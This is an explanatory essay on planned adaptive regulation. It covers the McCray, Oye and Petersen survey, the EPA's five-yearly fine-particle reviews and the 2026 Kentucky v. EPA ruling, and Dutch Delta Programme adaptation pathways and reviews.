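# Planned adaptation: regulation designed to revise itself as evidence accrues

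## What planned adaptation means and how few American rules had it

Planned adaptation is a way of regulating a risk that nobody yet understands well. The legislature or agency that makes a rule commits itself to re-examine it from scratch later, and assigns someone to produce new evidence for that review. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) named the practice in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, after searching American health, safety and environmental regulation for programmes that worked this way. Planned adaptation is a type of adaptive regulation, which covers any regulation with built-in means of revision, whether or not it also produces new evidence.

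Planned adaptation is needed because a rule reflects what officials knew when they wrote it. They have to make assumptions about how dangerous a substance or machine is, what controls will cost and how many people will comply, and assumptions that were reasonable at the time can become hard to defend. *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2016), which summarises a London conference held by the International Risk Governance Council (IRGC), includes an example from Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University. When engineers understood metal casting poorly, regulators required manufacturers to add extra metal to cast parts as a safety margin. Engineers now understand casting well, but the requirement remains. Morgan feared that regulators would set a similar margin for 3D-printed metal parts and cancel many of the benefits of 3D printing.

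McCray and colleagues add that officials usually present a finished rule as definitive, after which demand for better knowledge about it falls. Enforcement officers take over from rule-writers. Agencies direct their research money to upcoming decisions, and outside researchers and their funders see little reason to study a question the government has closed. Scientific curiosity does not prompt the research either, because the missing facts are mostly applied, such as what a control actually cost. If everyone knows the agency will reopen the rule, funders can see that someone will want the answer.

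### The two conditions

McCray and colleagues reserve the term "planned adaptation" for programmes that commit in advance to re-evaluating an existing policy from scratch and make a systematic effort to gather new factual information for that re-evaluation. A programme falls short if it revises or drops rules without a concerted effort to find out how they have worked, or if it studies how a rule has worked but has no way to use the findings to revise it.

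A simple example with invented numbers shows why both conditions matter. Suppose a rule costs society 50 per period. Its benefits are either 100 or 20 per period, with equal odds, and the regulator can find out which only through a study. The rule is therefore worth either 50 or minus 30 per period, and keeping it without examining it is worth 10 per period on average. After period one, the regulator may get a chance to review the rule and keep or repeal it for period two.

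| What happens after period one | Average worth of period two | Gain over leaving the rule alone |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; the rule stays | 10 | 0 |
| A review reveals the truth | 25 | 15 |
| A study is right 80% of the time | 17 | 7 |
| A study is no better than a coin toss | 10 | 0 |
| A study reveals the truth, but nobody can change the rule | 10 | 0 |
| The regulator repeals the rule without a study | 0 | −10 |

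A perfect review lets the regulator keep a good rule, worth 50, and drop a bad one, for an average value of 25. With the 80% study, a favourable finding comes half the time, and the rule is then worth 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 30 = 34. After an unfavourable finding it is worth 0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 30 = −14, so the regulator repeals it. The average value with this study is therefore half of 34, or 17. If the study is right less than 62.5% of the time, the rule is worth keeping on average even after an unfavourable finding, so the study cannot change the decision and adds no value.

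Reviews also take money and staff time. A review that costs 10 is worth holding if it is always right. If it is right only 80% of the time, it gains 7 in each period the rule has left, so it is worth holding only if more than one period remains. Lori Bennear, an economist, and Jonathan Wiener, a lawyer, both at Duke University, apply the same argument to real agencies in *Pursuing Periodic Review of Agency Regulation* (The Regulatory Review, 2021). They argue that reviews should be more frequent where conditions change quickly and there is much to learn, and less frequent where each review burdens the agency and society more. They also observe that American statutes that fix a review interval typically give no reason for the number of years.

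The toy example assumes that the regulator knows the odds. Much of the interest in planned adaptation concerns deep uncertainty, where experts cannot agree on the model of a problem, the odds of its outcomes or how to value them. Nobody can then calculate the example's 10 or 17. At the London conference, Petersen tied planned adaptation closely to this condition and warned that research aimed at the gaps in knowledge may increase the uncertainty, even while describing it better.

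Warren Walker and colleagues make a case for revisable rules under deep uncertainty that does not require knowing the probabilities of different outcomes. In a 2010 passage reproduced in IRGC's *A short introduction to ‘Planned Adaptive Regulation’* (2015), they argue that policy changes are inevitable in such conditions, and that a government does better to plan for them at the outset than to make them ad hoc. At the London conference, Robert Lempert of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, described a method in which analysts start with a proposed strategy, look for the conditions under which it would fail, and add measures against those failures. Planners for the Colorado River basin used this method to draw up a plan with near-term actions, trends to monitor and further actions to hold in reserve.

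### The survey of 32 initiatives

The U.S. government had been promising to review old rules for decades before McCray and colleagues looked for planned adaptation in them. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 lets affected groups ask an agency to amend a rule, and an agency that declines to consider the request must explain why. Presidents Carter, Reagan, George H. W. Bush and Clinton all told agencies to review their existing rules, and in 1992 Bush gave them 90 days to do it. In 2002 the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees regulation, reported that the public had nominated 71 rules for reconsideration. It placed 23 of them in a category that required the issuing agency to defend the rule in writing.

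Very little of this left a public record of results. The exception was the 1992 exercise, which required every agency to file a report. Even there, Murray Weidenbaum, an economist who had advised Reagan and Bush on regulatory reform, later found it hard to identify specific changes that had followed.

McCray and colleagues started with those agency reports. Two government lawyers had summarised the reports, from nearly 40 agencies, in 1996, but the summary yielded only eleven candidates. The researchers found twelve more by asking administrative lawyers, agency staff and others. Adding nine government-wide measures brought the list to 32 federal initiatives. Of the 23 agency programmes, 19 were in environment, health and safety, and four were in security and economic fields.

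The researchers first checked whether each initiative was authentic, meaning that an agency had carried it out and that it affected the substance of rules and not just paperwork. More than half of the initiatives failed. Six of these were policy statements that promised a review every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that any of those reviews had taken place. They also could not confirm a plan by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to have the public nominate its "worst three" rules.

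They then applied the two conditions of their definition. They excluded a few initiatives because agencies had changed or abolished rules without trying to find out what the rules had done. They excluded several more because agencies had studied the effects of their rules but had not revised the rules in response. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, for instance, had published a series of studies on the effects of its past safety rules, but its staff, when interviewed, knew of no case where the agency had used one to adjust a rule.

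Of the five programmes that remained, the fullest example of planned adaptation was the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) system of air-quality limits, which Congress requires the agency to review every five years. The other four covered aviation safety, drug safety, human nutrition and animal nutrition.

The figure of five out of 32 came from a search that the authors describe as informal, so it does not measure how common planned adaptation is in American regulation. The list left out any programme that none of their contacts mentioned, and initiatives they could not confirm may still have existed. They looked only at the United States, and mostly at one field. They judge planned adaptation "at least minimally effective" because certain programmes gathered knowledge and revised rules. They did not test whether it improves outcomes, and they made no comparison with similar hazards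 under rules that nobody reviewed.

Bennear and Wiener's later work for a federal body that advises on agency procedure gives some broader support to the finding that planned adaptation is rare. They found at least 20 statutes that require reviews "every X years" and at least 20 that require them "periodically" or "from time to time", and they concluded that agencies conduct these reviews inconsistently. Their interviews suggested that agencies are more likely to hold a review when a statute specifically requires it and states the interval. They counted scheduled reviews, a wider category than planned adaptation, because a statute can set a review date without providing for new research.

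### Aviation, drugs and nutrition

In aviation, a review starts with a trigger, an observable event named in advance, rather than on a set date. The trigger is an accident. The FAA certifies that an aircraft design is airworthy, and a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates when something goes wrong. The Board keeps "go-teams" ready to examine every civil aviation accident, maintains a database of accidents to find patterns that no single crash would reveal, and studies near misses. McCray and colleagues consider this standing capacity to investigate the planned part of the adaptation.

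The Board was part of the Department of Transportation, which also houses the FAA, until a scandal led Congress to make it independent in 1975. Cargo doors on some DC-10 airliners had failed in flight in 1974, and critics charged that the manufacturer, the FAA and the White House had resisted the Board's recommendations on the problem. FAA staff still join some investigations, but the Board excludes them when it decides the probable cause of an accident.

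The Board can only recommend changes, but by the time of the survey the responsible authorities had adopted more than 80% of its well over 10,000 recommendations across all forms of transport. This is strong evidence that its findings lead to changes, but weaker evidence of the first condition, because an investigation begins with a particular failure and need not lead anyone to reconsider a whole rule.

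Drug safety regulation qualified as planned adaptation only in what the authors call a weak form. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a medicine based on trials in fairly small groups of fairly healthy adults, and much larger and more varied populations then take it. The agency's surveillance programme relied on doctors to report harm. A busy doctor had to suspect the drug, question his or her own choice of treatment, and take the time to report the problem. The programme could provide little information about how well a drug worked in practice, and it had provided no systematic information about unapproved uses. After the serious side effects of the painkiller Vioxx made headlines, the Institute of Medicine, part of the National Academies, made 25 proposals in a 2006 report, *The Future of Drug Safety*.

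The central proposal was to require a review of everything known about each new drug after five years on the market. The FDA office that approves new drugs would share authority over the outcome with a strengthened safety office. A new public–private partnership would raise money for the necessary studies, and manufacturers might contribute. Their contributions would place part of the burden of reducing uncertainty on the regulated industry, which no other programme in the survey did.

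Much of what makes the drug case interesting therefore existed only as a design when the paper was written. Speaking in London six years later, Oye himself listed the Vioxx crisis among cautionary examples of systems that were adaptive only in name. He considered a newer European approach exemplary. Under that approach, the regulator first approves a drug for the patients likely to benefit most, then widens or alters the licence as data come in.

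In the two nutrition programmes, the commitment to revise lasted longer than the funding. Since the 1940s a panel of university scientists, the Food and Nutrition Board, has revised the recommended daily intakes of vitamins and other nutrients, which are used in food labels and official dietary advice. Government agencies pay for the work but may not choose the panel's members or approve its drafts. For decades the panel reviewed its figures about every five years. Core funding from the National Institutes of Health ended in 1995, and after that each review had to wait for a group of sponsors. The 2008 review of vitamin D and calcium needed nine sponsoring agencies, two of them Canadian.

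The animal programme followed a similar course. The National Academies publish nutrient requirements for some 30 species, which state governments apply to animal feed. Experts have to keep revising these requirements because breeding changes the animals. They had revised the figures for horses twice since 1980 and for dogs three times since 1970. As support from the two main federal sponsors declined, reviews came to depend on whatever consortium the Academies could assemble. By 2010, both programmes still produced evidence, but the timing of their next reviews was no longer assured.

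In all five programmes, the people who reassess the evidence do not decide what to do about the rule. In four of them, the National Academies, which guard their independence from sponsors, take part in the work. The paper also observes that planned adaptation came from outside the agencies, and documents this for three cases. Congress ordered the air-quality reviews and made the Safety Board independent, and the Institute of Medicine made the drug proposals. The paper gives no such history for nutrition.

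### Why agencies and firms resist it

If planned adaptation has to be imposed on agencies, they presumably see drawbacks in it. McCray and colleagues conjecture that a rule that may soon soften is harder to enforce, because it seems unfair to make a firm comply with it today, and that an agency that changes its mind looks weak or open to political pressure. Some officials told the researchers that their budgets barely covered writing new rules and that revisiting old ones was a luxury.

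The silence of outside groups puzzled the authors more. Companies and public-interest groups regularly go to court against new rules they think mistaken, so one might expect both to welcome a chance to have rules reviewed again with better evidence. The authors speculate that firms prefer a poor rule to a changing one, because changes upset business plans, and that public-interest groups expect to be outspent if they must argue over the same rule every few years. Oye later added that established firms have already adapted to the existing rules and expect revisions to make them stricter and seldom looser.

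Wiener and Bennear (2019), in *Institutional Roles and Goals for Retrospective Regulatory Analysis*, note that governments in the United States and Europe routinely analyse a rule's likely effects before adopting it but seldom study its actual effects afterwards, although politicians of both parties have called for both kinds of analysis. The conjectures above do not fully explain this contrast. They argue that it arises partly because requests for retrospective study nearly always go to the agency that wrote the rule. That agency has the data and the legal power to act, but it must take staff from other work and may have to criticise its own past decisions. Their argument fits the separation of roles in all five surviving programmes.

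The hardest objection to planned adaptation is that companies need stable rules, which would be true even if everyone were diligent and willing to admit mistakes. A company that builds a plant to last decades needs to know what the law will require of it. The IRGC replied in a 2015 note that some instability is unavoidable, since the science and the technology change whatever the regulator does. A supposedly final rule grows more outdated until high costs or a crisis force an abrupt overhaul, while a planned review at least gives warning.

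In *Flexible Regulation and Technological Innovation*, Morgan describes a more practical answer that he and his colleagues proposed while designing rules for the underground storage of carbon dioxide. A standing committee of the National Research Council, the working arm of the National Academies, would gather experience from storage projects around the world, and the EPA would revisit its standard every eight years. An industry group was alarmed and said, "We need certainty, don't change things on us over time." The group accepted the proposal after Morgan and his colleagues explained that a review would change the general framework but not operating licences already issued, unless a major risk was involved.

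This is one group's response to a proposal, as reported by its author, but it shows more exactly what the firms objected to. They could accept new terms for future projects but feared new terms for money already spent. The compromise has drawbacks, because existing sites keep operating under rules based on old knowledge and someone has to decide which risks count as major. In the toy example, if half of the regulated activity runs under protected licences, a perfect review gains 7.5 instead of 15.

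### Discretionary and automatic adjustment

Predictability can also come from writing the revision itself into the rule. *Adaptive Regulation* (2019), Harvard Kennedy School's notice of a seminar by Wiener, lists "discretionary versus automatic adjustments" among the choices in a framework he was developing with Bennear. Officials make discretionary adjustments after considering the evidence, whereas automatic adjustments follow a formula that the rule's drafters set in advance.

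Bennear and Wiener, in *Instrument Choice for Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies*, make much the same distinction in different terms. They call regulation "planned" if the regulator must act before anything changes, as with the air-quality limits, and "intrinsic" if it adjusts without the regulator acting. Their example of the intrinsic kind is the permit reserve in the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, a carbon market run by a group of eastern American states. The reserve releases extra permits when the price passes a preset level. Their definition of "planned" is looser than McCray and colleagues' because it does not require a programme of new research.

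An automatic rule avoids several of the obstacles to review. Firms can read the formula before they invest, and a reluctant agency does not have to reopen its own work. But the drafters must know at the start what to measure and which values should trigger a change. Bennear and Wiener therefore ask regulators to consider whether they have enough data to set thresholds now. Under deep uncertainty, regulators often do not. A permit reserve can respond quickly to a rise in permit prices, but it does not account for new findings about the harm that carbon dioxide does. Someone has to re-examine the emissions limit itself to take those findings into account.

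## American air-quality limits and their five-year reviews

Congress requires that kind of re-examination for air-quality limits, the 2010 survey's fullest example of planned adaptation. The EPA's National Ambient Air Quality Standards (NAAQS) limit the concentration of six common pollutants in outdoor air. Since 1977, section 109(d) of the Clean Air Act has required the EPA Administrator to complete a "thorough review" of every limit and the science behind it every five years.

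The limits on airborne particles have followed research closely, but they also show how much a review can depend on who is in office. The particles come from wildfires, dust, farming, engines and factories. Researchers have linked them to heart attacks, irregular heartbeat and aggravated asthma (Vargas, 2026, *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA’s 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*).

### How a review works

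EPA staff first evaluate the research on a pollutant in an Integrated Science Assessment, which must reflect the latest knowledge of the pollutant's effects on health and welfare. The Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, an outside body of seven experts, comments on the draft. Staff then write a policy assessment, which sets out what the science implies for the limit and which options it could support, and the committee also comments on that. The committee's recommendation is due about a year before the Administrator's deadline.

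The Administrator proposes a decision, takes public comments and issues a final rule. The primary limit must protect public health with "an adequate margin of safety", and the Supreme Court held in 2001 that the Administrator may not consider costs in setting it. States can consider costs and feasibility later, when they work out how to meet the limit.

The committee only advises, but an Administrator who departs from its advice in any important respect must publish the reasons, and companies, states and health groups can challenge them in court. In 2006 the Administrator kept the annual limit on fine particles at 15 micrograms per cubic metre (µg/m³), although the committee had recommended a lower one. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears all challenges to these national limits, rejected the decision in 2009 because the agency had not adequately explained it.

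### From total dust to fine particles

The first particle limit, set in 1971, covered total suspended particles, meaning airborne dust of almost any size. Researchers then found that the nose and throat trap most large particles while smaller ones reach the lungs, so in 1987 the EPA replaced the original limit with one for particles under 10 micrometres across. Studies of whole city populations later linked even smaller particles to early deaths, and in 1997 the EPA added limits for those under 2.5 micrometres, known as PM2.5. It set the annual limit at 15 µg/m³ and lowered it to 12 in 2013. These reviews changed which particles the EPA measured as well as the amount it allowed, and an automatic formula tied to total dust could not have made the first kind of change.

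The 1997 decision was controversial because it relied on statistical associations that nobody could fully explain. Congress responded by funding a ten-year research programme on particles, with priorities set by a committee of the National Research Council. The programme addressed questions that reviewers would later have to answer, such as which components of the particles are harmful and how outdoor readings relate to what people breathe. The research and the compulsory review together meet both conditions of planned adaptation.

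Average PM2.5 concentrations across the country fell from 13.5 to 7.6 µg/m³ in the first two decades of this century, according to EPA figures cited in the Kentucky Attorney General's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, which asked the Supreme Court in 2026 to hear a case against the latest limit. The fall alone does not show how much the reviews achieved, because separate rules for vehicles and power stations were also in force.

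The reviews have rarely been on time. Congress set the first deadline for the end of 1980, so nine reviews had fallen due by the end of 2020. For particles, the EPA completed five, in 1987, 1997, 2006, 2013 and 2020. The legal deadline gives outsiders grounds to sue for a review, and the 1997 decision came after the American Lung Association did so and a federal court set a date. The law firm Jenner & Block, in *NAAQS* (2026), describes the process as politicised, because the limits affect whether companies can build new plants or expand old ones.

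### The decisions of 2020 and 2024

The two most recent decisions on the annual PM2.5 limit came just over three years apart, under different presidents, and reached different results. The D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026) describes both in detail.

The 2020 decision concluded a scheduled review. The committee split over whether to keep the limit at 12. Members who wanted to keep it saw substantial uncertainty in the evidence linking fine particles to death and serious illness. Those who wanted to lower it pointed to recent studies that had found harm in places where the long-term average was already below 12. The Administrator sided with the members who wanted to keep the limit.

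President Biden took office the next month and ordered agencies to review a list of earlier decisions, including this one. In June 2021 the EPA announced that it would reconsider the limit. Its staff wrote a supplement to the 2019 science assessment rather than a new assessment. The supplement covered selected studies that had appeared too late for the 2019 assessment, and the staff published it in May 2022 with a new policy assessment.

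| | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Occasion | Scheduled review | Off-cycle revision |
| Scientific basis | Full assessment of 2019 | The same assessment plus a supplement |
| Committee's view of 12 µg/m³ | Split | Unanimous that it was too high |
| Range the committee favoured | No agreement | Majority 8 to 10, minority 10 to 11 |
| Study figure the Administrator stressed | Average across studies, 13.5 | Lowest among key studies, 9.3 |
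| Annual limit | 12 | 9 |

Each study compares people's health with the pollution where they live, and reports the average concentration for the population it covered. In 2020 the Administrator averaged these figures across the American studies that used ground monitors. The result, 13.5, was above the existing limit of 12, which suggested that the limit was already protective. His successor instead set the limit slightly below the lowest average in the key American studies.

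New evidence and a different method both contributed to the change. The study that reported 9.3 was one of the newer ones, but a single low figure has little effect on an average across many studies. That figure could justify a limit of 9 only because the Administrator had decided to work from the lowest figure. The EPA had already used this method in 2013, when it chose 12 after studies found harm at averages between 12.8 and 14.8, and the D.C. Circuit had upheld that approach.

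The committee's move from a split to unanimity may reflect changes in its membership as well as the persuasiveness of the new studies. The EPA reconstituted the committee in 2021, and the Administrator selected its seven members and appointed a separate panel of particle specialists to support them. Only two members of the earlier committee remained. One of them had supported keeping the limit at 12 and now found it inadequate.

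That member's change of mind cannot be a result of replacing people, so it is some evidence that the new studies mattered, though it comes from only one person. Nobody asked the full 2020 committee to consider the supplement, so we cannot tell from the two votes whether evidence alone moved the limit or whether the new members also made a difference.

Evidence alone could not have settled the exact number. Scientists have found no concentration of fine particles below which harm stops, and the effects become harder to detect as concentrations fall, so the Administrator has to decide how much remaining risk is acceptable and how much weight to give to uncertain findings. Industry groups argued that the EPA's own analysis supported a limit of 10, because the agency had acknowledged that a limit 15–18% above the average concentration in a study would generally keep exposures below the levels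 with the strongest evidence of harm. For the study with an average of 9.3, that would allow a limit of about 10.7 to 11. The Administrator chose 9 to protect people in the most polluted places.

### Kentucky v. EPA

Industry groups and 25 states challenged the 2024 limit in the D.C. Circuit. The EPA defended it at first, including at the hearing in December 2024. After President Trump returned to office, the agency asked the court to pause the case and said it intended to write a replacement rule. In November 2025 it agreed with the challengers that the rule was unlawful and asked the court to strike it down. It also called any future rule-making "irrelevant".

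If the court had agreed, the limit would have returned to 12 without a new science assessment, advice from the committee or public comment. The rule would have changed without further learning, although the agency argued in court that its previous leaders had also learned too little before changing it.

On 26 June 2026 three judges unanimously refused the request and upheld the limit. The main dispute was over two sentences in section 109(d). In the first, Congress requires a "thorough review" every five years. In the second, it allows the Administrator to review and revise the limits "earlier or more frequently". The challengers and the EPA argued that an early revision needs the same thorough review. The judges disagreed because Congress left "thorough" out of the second sentence and because the Administrator had been able to revise the limits since 1970, seven years before Congress added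 the five-year cycle. They also held that the ban on considering costs applies to deciding whether to revise a limit as well as to choosing its level.

The judges' practical argument was that if staff had to reassess all the science whenever a few important studies appeared, they would spend time on research unlikely to affect the result, and the limit would fall behind the evidence. The particle reviews' record of missed deadlines supports this concern. An early revision also does not cancel the next scheduled review, so studies that a supplement leaves out should be considered later.

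In their petition to the Supreme Court, the states reply that the science had barely changed and that the real change was political. By their count, the EPA considered only two new studies based on ground monitors, and only one reported an average below 12. The agency acknowledged many of the same uncertainties as in 2020 but gave them less weight. The states fear that any new Administrator could now reverse a predecessor by commissioning a narrow supplement on favourable studies. They point out that before 2024 the EPA had never completed an off-cycle revision of this kind. It had twice started to reconsider its ozone limit early and abandoned both attempts.

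The judges considered other safeguards sufficient. An off-cycle revision must still protect health, and the Administrator must still give reasons that fit the evidence. Anyone who thinks the agency has ignored a relevant study can object during the public comment period. Industry groups did so in this case but dropped the point on appeal, and no challenger claimed in court that the Administrator had overlooked an important study. The case therefore provides little evidence that the EPA hid inconvenient research.

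The safeguards may be weaker in a closer case. Judges defer heavily to the agency on scientific questions, and the states say that the D.C. Circuit has never struck down a tighter primary limit as unreasonable on the evidence. The ruling could also help a future Administrator who wants to loosen a limit, since the judges did not restrict early revisions to those that tighten one.

Even so, requiring a full review every time would not solve the problem the states describe. The 2020 decision followed a full review, and the Administrator still had to choose between two groups of experts who read the same studies differently. A thorough review makes it harder to leave studies out, but does not determine how an Administrator should weigh them or who should sit on the committee. Health and environmental groups, among others, challenged the 2020 decision in court, but the D.C. Circuit has not ruled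 on it and has kept the case on hold for more than five years at the request of both administrations.

### Where the limit stands now

The states and a coalition of industry groups petitioned the Supreme Court in August 2026. Both ask whether an early revision requires a thorough review and whether the EPA must consider costs before starting one. Four justices must vote to hear the case (Chemnick 2026, *Industry asks Supreme Court to scuttle Biden soot standards*). *PM2.5 violations after D.C. Circuit ruling* (Jones 2026) reported no decision on the petitions as of 17 November. The limit of 9 remains in force.

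Much of the limit's practical effect depends on the EPA designating which areas meet it and which do not, a step the agency has not finished. States must then write plans to clean up the areas that fail. Congress allows two years for the designations, which made them due in February 2026. A group of senators wrote in *PM2.5 Letter to EPA on Area Designations* (2026), published by Senator Blunt Rochester's office, that the agency had apparently not sent states the notices due in October 2025.

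Health and environmental groups sued over the delay. In July 2026, federal judge Haywood Gilliam in California found that the EPA had broken the law and gave it until 6 February 2027 to comply (Inside Climate News, *EPA Violated Key Soot Standard in Clean Air Act, Court Rules*). On 2 October, the agency announced how it intends to make the designations (EPA, *Particle Pollution Designations for the 2024 Revised Annual PM2.5 NAAQS*).

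For permits, however, the EPA applied the new limit immediately, including to applications that companies had already submitted. The states say they spent millions of dollars and thousands of staff hours preparing their initial proposals for the designations.

If the EPA meets the new deadline, it will have taken three years to identify the areas where the air is too polluted. States will then have 18 months to submit plans for cleaning it up.

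## Dutch flood protection: six-yearly reviews and measures prepared in advance

Flood defences take much longer to prepare than clean-air plans. Replacing a storm surge barrier takes decades, so a government has to start well before the old one becomes inadequate. The Netherlands does this through the Delta Programme, its national plan for flood safety, freshwater supply and land use that can cope with extreme weather. The programme combines a review every six years with measures that planners work out in advance.

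Two-thirds of the Netherlands is vulnerable to flooding from the sea or large rivers. In 1953 a North Sea storm killed 1,836 people, and the government spent the following decades building the Delta Works, a system of dams, dikes and barriers. Experts had foreseen many of the risks, but as Judge and Petersen note in *Planned Adaptive Regulation*, the political agreement and money to act came only after the disaster. In 2007 the government appointed a commission to find ways to prevent future disasters, and the Delta Programme grew out of its advice.

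### Dynamic adaptive policy pathways

In *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013), Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues set out a method for this sort of planning under deep uncertainty and tried it on a Dutch problem. They built it by combining two complementary older methods.

In an older method called adaptive policymaking, planners draw up a basic plan, consider how it might fail, and add protective actions from the start. They then choose what to monitor, called signposts, and set a trigger value for each at which a prepared response begins. The response may be a small correction, or a complete reassessment if the plan's main assumptions no longer hold. The method offers little guidance on which actions should come first.

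The other method, adaptation pathways, covers the order in which measures are taken. For each measure, planners estimate the adaptation tipping point, the conditions under which the measure stops meeting its objective. Those conditions arrive at different times in different scenarios, so planners run many scenarios and look at the spread of dates. A rough estimate is enough, such as 50 years on average, 40 at the earliest and 60 at the latest. They draw the results like a metro map, where each measure is a line that ends at its tipping point and stations show where the government could transfer to another measure. Every route on the map meets the objective, so people can choose between routes by cost and side effects. Planners can then use adaptive policymaking to turn a route into a plan with monitoring and backup measures, a step the map does not cover.

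The combined method has ten steps. Haasnoot and colleagues illustrated them with the IJsselmeer, a large lake that supplies much of the country with fresh water in dry periods. Planners first describe the area, the main uncertainties and their objectives. For the IJsselmeer, the objectives were no floods for 100 years, a water shortage about once in ten years at most, and no harm to nature. The scenarios included a sea-level rise of 35 to 85 cm by 2100 and a Dutch population of 12 to 24 million. In the second step, planners compare the objectives with what would happen under existing policy. They then list possible measures (step three) and estimate how well and how long each would work (step four). Some of the estimates for freshwater supply follow.

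| Measure | Works until about | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible lake levels under the existing plan | 2030–2040 | Minor or none |
| Lake level of +0.1 m with existing infrastructure | 2050–2060 | Minor or none |
| More efficient regional water use | 2050–2070 | Low |
| Spring lake level of +0.6 m with adapted infrastructure | 2070–2090 | Low |
| Spring lake level of +1.1 m with adapted infrastructure | After 2100 | Moderate |
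| Crops that tolerate salt or drought | After 2100 | Moderate |

In step five, planners link the measures into pathways and discard illogical sequences. Beginning with the largest measure makes little sense, for example, because it may prove unnecessary and the government can still build it later. Some choices also rule out others. If the government installs large pumps to keep the lake at its present level while the sea rises, it can no longer store extra water by raising the lake.

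In step six, planners select a few preferred pathways that suit people with different values. Those who trust government control might prefer to manage water levels, while those who put nature first might prefer to reduce demand. The pathways can share early measures, which are the easiest to agree on. In step seven, planners add signposts, triggers and actions that keep options open, such as building rules that leave room for a higher lake. Crop area and type are a good signpost for water demand because they change slowly and officials can measure them well.

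Step eight combines all this into a plan that separates what to do now from what can wait. For the IJsselmeer, raising the lake level substantially could wait until about 2080, so the plan started with flexible levels and more efficient use of water. The last two steps are to carry out the first measures and to monitor the signposts for a trigger to begin the remaining ones.

Haasnoot and colleagues present this as a tentative first test. They relied on expert judgement and earlier model results, and assumed that the climate and the economy would change at a steady pace. Newer model results mentioned in the same paper suggested that existing policy might meet the once-in-ten-years target for about 50 years, rather than the 30 they first estimated. The Netherlands has no parallel plan to compare with its own, and they quote an earlier warning that without such a comparison, monitoring a single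 plan over time cannot prove that a planning method works.

### When a decision is due

The government must choose a measure's successor before the measure reaches its tipping point, because the successor takes time to build. Suppose a dike is adequate for up to 50 cm of sea-level rise and a replacement takes 20 years to build. The government must choose the replacement by the time the observed rise reaches 50 cm minus the amount the sea will rise during those 20 years.

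| Rate of rise | Rise during construction | Observed rise when the decision is due | Years until the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mm a year | 20 cm | 30 cm | 30 |
| 15 mm a year | 30 cm | 20 cm | 13 |

The trigger therefore depends on the rate of change as well as the level. If the sea rises by 15 mm a year instead of 10, the decision must come 17 years earlier. If officials still wait for 30 cm, they decide in year 20 and finish the new dike in year 40. The old one becomes inadequate in year 33, so the people behind it are underprotected for almost seven years. The opposite mistake is safer. If officials expect 15 mm a year and the sea rises by only 10, the new dike is ready ten years early, but they have spent the money sooner than necessary and chosen the design with less knowledge.

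Planned adaptation commits a regulator to re-examine a rule with new evidence. In a pathways study, analysts work out beforehand which measures could follow and when to choose between them. They take the objective as given, whereas a re-examination can change it, as happened with Dutch flood standards in 2017.

The older standards were based on the chance of water rising above a dike, and a 1995 statute set a protection level for each of 53 rings of defences. After more than a decade of research, the government introduced standards based on a person's risk of dying in a flood, with a basic level of 1 in 100,000 a year. This changed what officials measure, as did the EPA's move from total dust to fine particles. Judge and Petersen explain that engineers can now account for other ways a dike can fail, and that authorities can meet a standard partly through reliable evacuation.

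A change of this kind also moves the tipping points. If a stricter standard made the dike in the example adequate only up to 40 cm, then with a rise of 10 mm a year, the decision would be due at 20 cm of rise instead of 30 cm. A government that had already observed 25 cm would be five years late in making it.

Petersen and Judge draw practical lessons for planned adaptation from the Delta Programme. Petersen was one of the three researchers who named the approach. The programme used 14 pathways that ran to 2100. In their account, the pathways helped politicians and officials see several possible futures and built support for keeping long-term options open. In many cases, however, planners found it too complex to calculate the value of the added flexibility.

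### Who reviews the Delta Programme

The Delta Act of 2012 protects the programme from short-term politics. It requires a programme that goes to parliament every year and is reviewed periodically. It also created a Delta Fund, with an average of €1.25 billion a year until 2032, and formalised the role of an independent Delta Commissioner, who can report to parliament and propose investments but cannot take the decisions. The minister describes the programme as the commissioner's annual proposal in the Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Vaststelling van de begrotingsstaat van het Deltafonds voor het jaar 2026* (2025). The people who assess the evidence are thus separate from those who act on it, as in the American programmes that McCray and colleagues identified.

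Between reviews, a Signal Group looks for developments that might require a change of plan and advises the commissioner every year. Its members come from the national weather institute KNMI, the water research institute Deltares, Statistics Netherlands and other bodies. According to the Delta Programme, the group warned that sea-level rise might be accelerating, which led the minister to start a long-term research programme on sea-level rise in 2019. The second condition of planned adaptation calls for this kind of research.

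The first six-yearly review appeared in the 2021 programme. It confirmed the general direction and made fairly small changes to the national decisions and regional strategies. The reviewers wanted more attention to carrying out the plans, to sea-level rise after 2050, and to the links between flood safety, freshwater and land use. Severe droughts had also led people to ask whether 30 years was too long for the planned works.

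### The second review

Work on the second review began in mid-2023. The Delta Programme's *Deltaprogramma 2025* (2024) covers the material then becoming available, including KNMI's 2023 climate scenarios, updated scenarios for the delta and the sea-level research. Commissioner Co Verdaas delivered the review's results to the infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans, on 7 September 2026.

This time the review concluded that continuing on the current course was not an option. Deltaprogramma's *Het leven in de Nederlandse delta gaat ingrijpend veranderen* (2026) reports that the climate is changing faster than planners had expected, with more severe effects than they had thought possible. The review calls for large new pumps at IJmuiden, on the North Sea coast, and later on the Afsluitdijk, the dam that separates the IJsselmeer from the sea. It also calls for the government to reserve land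 along the rivers soon so that it can widen them at bottlenecks. People in some areas will have to accept saltier water, and some farmers will have to change how they farm.

Verdaas also said the country should at least double its spending on flood defences, freshwater and climate-proofing. It now spends about 1% of GDP, or just over €11 billion a year, according to the broadcaster NOS, cited in DutchNews' *Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns* (2026). NOS put the cost of the IJmuiden works alone at around €2 billion.

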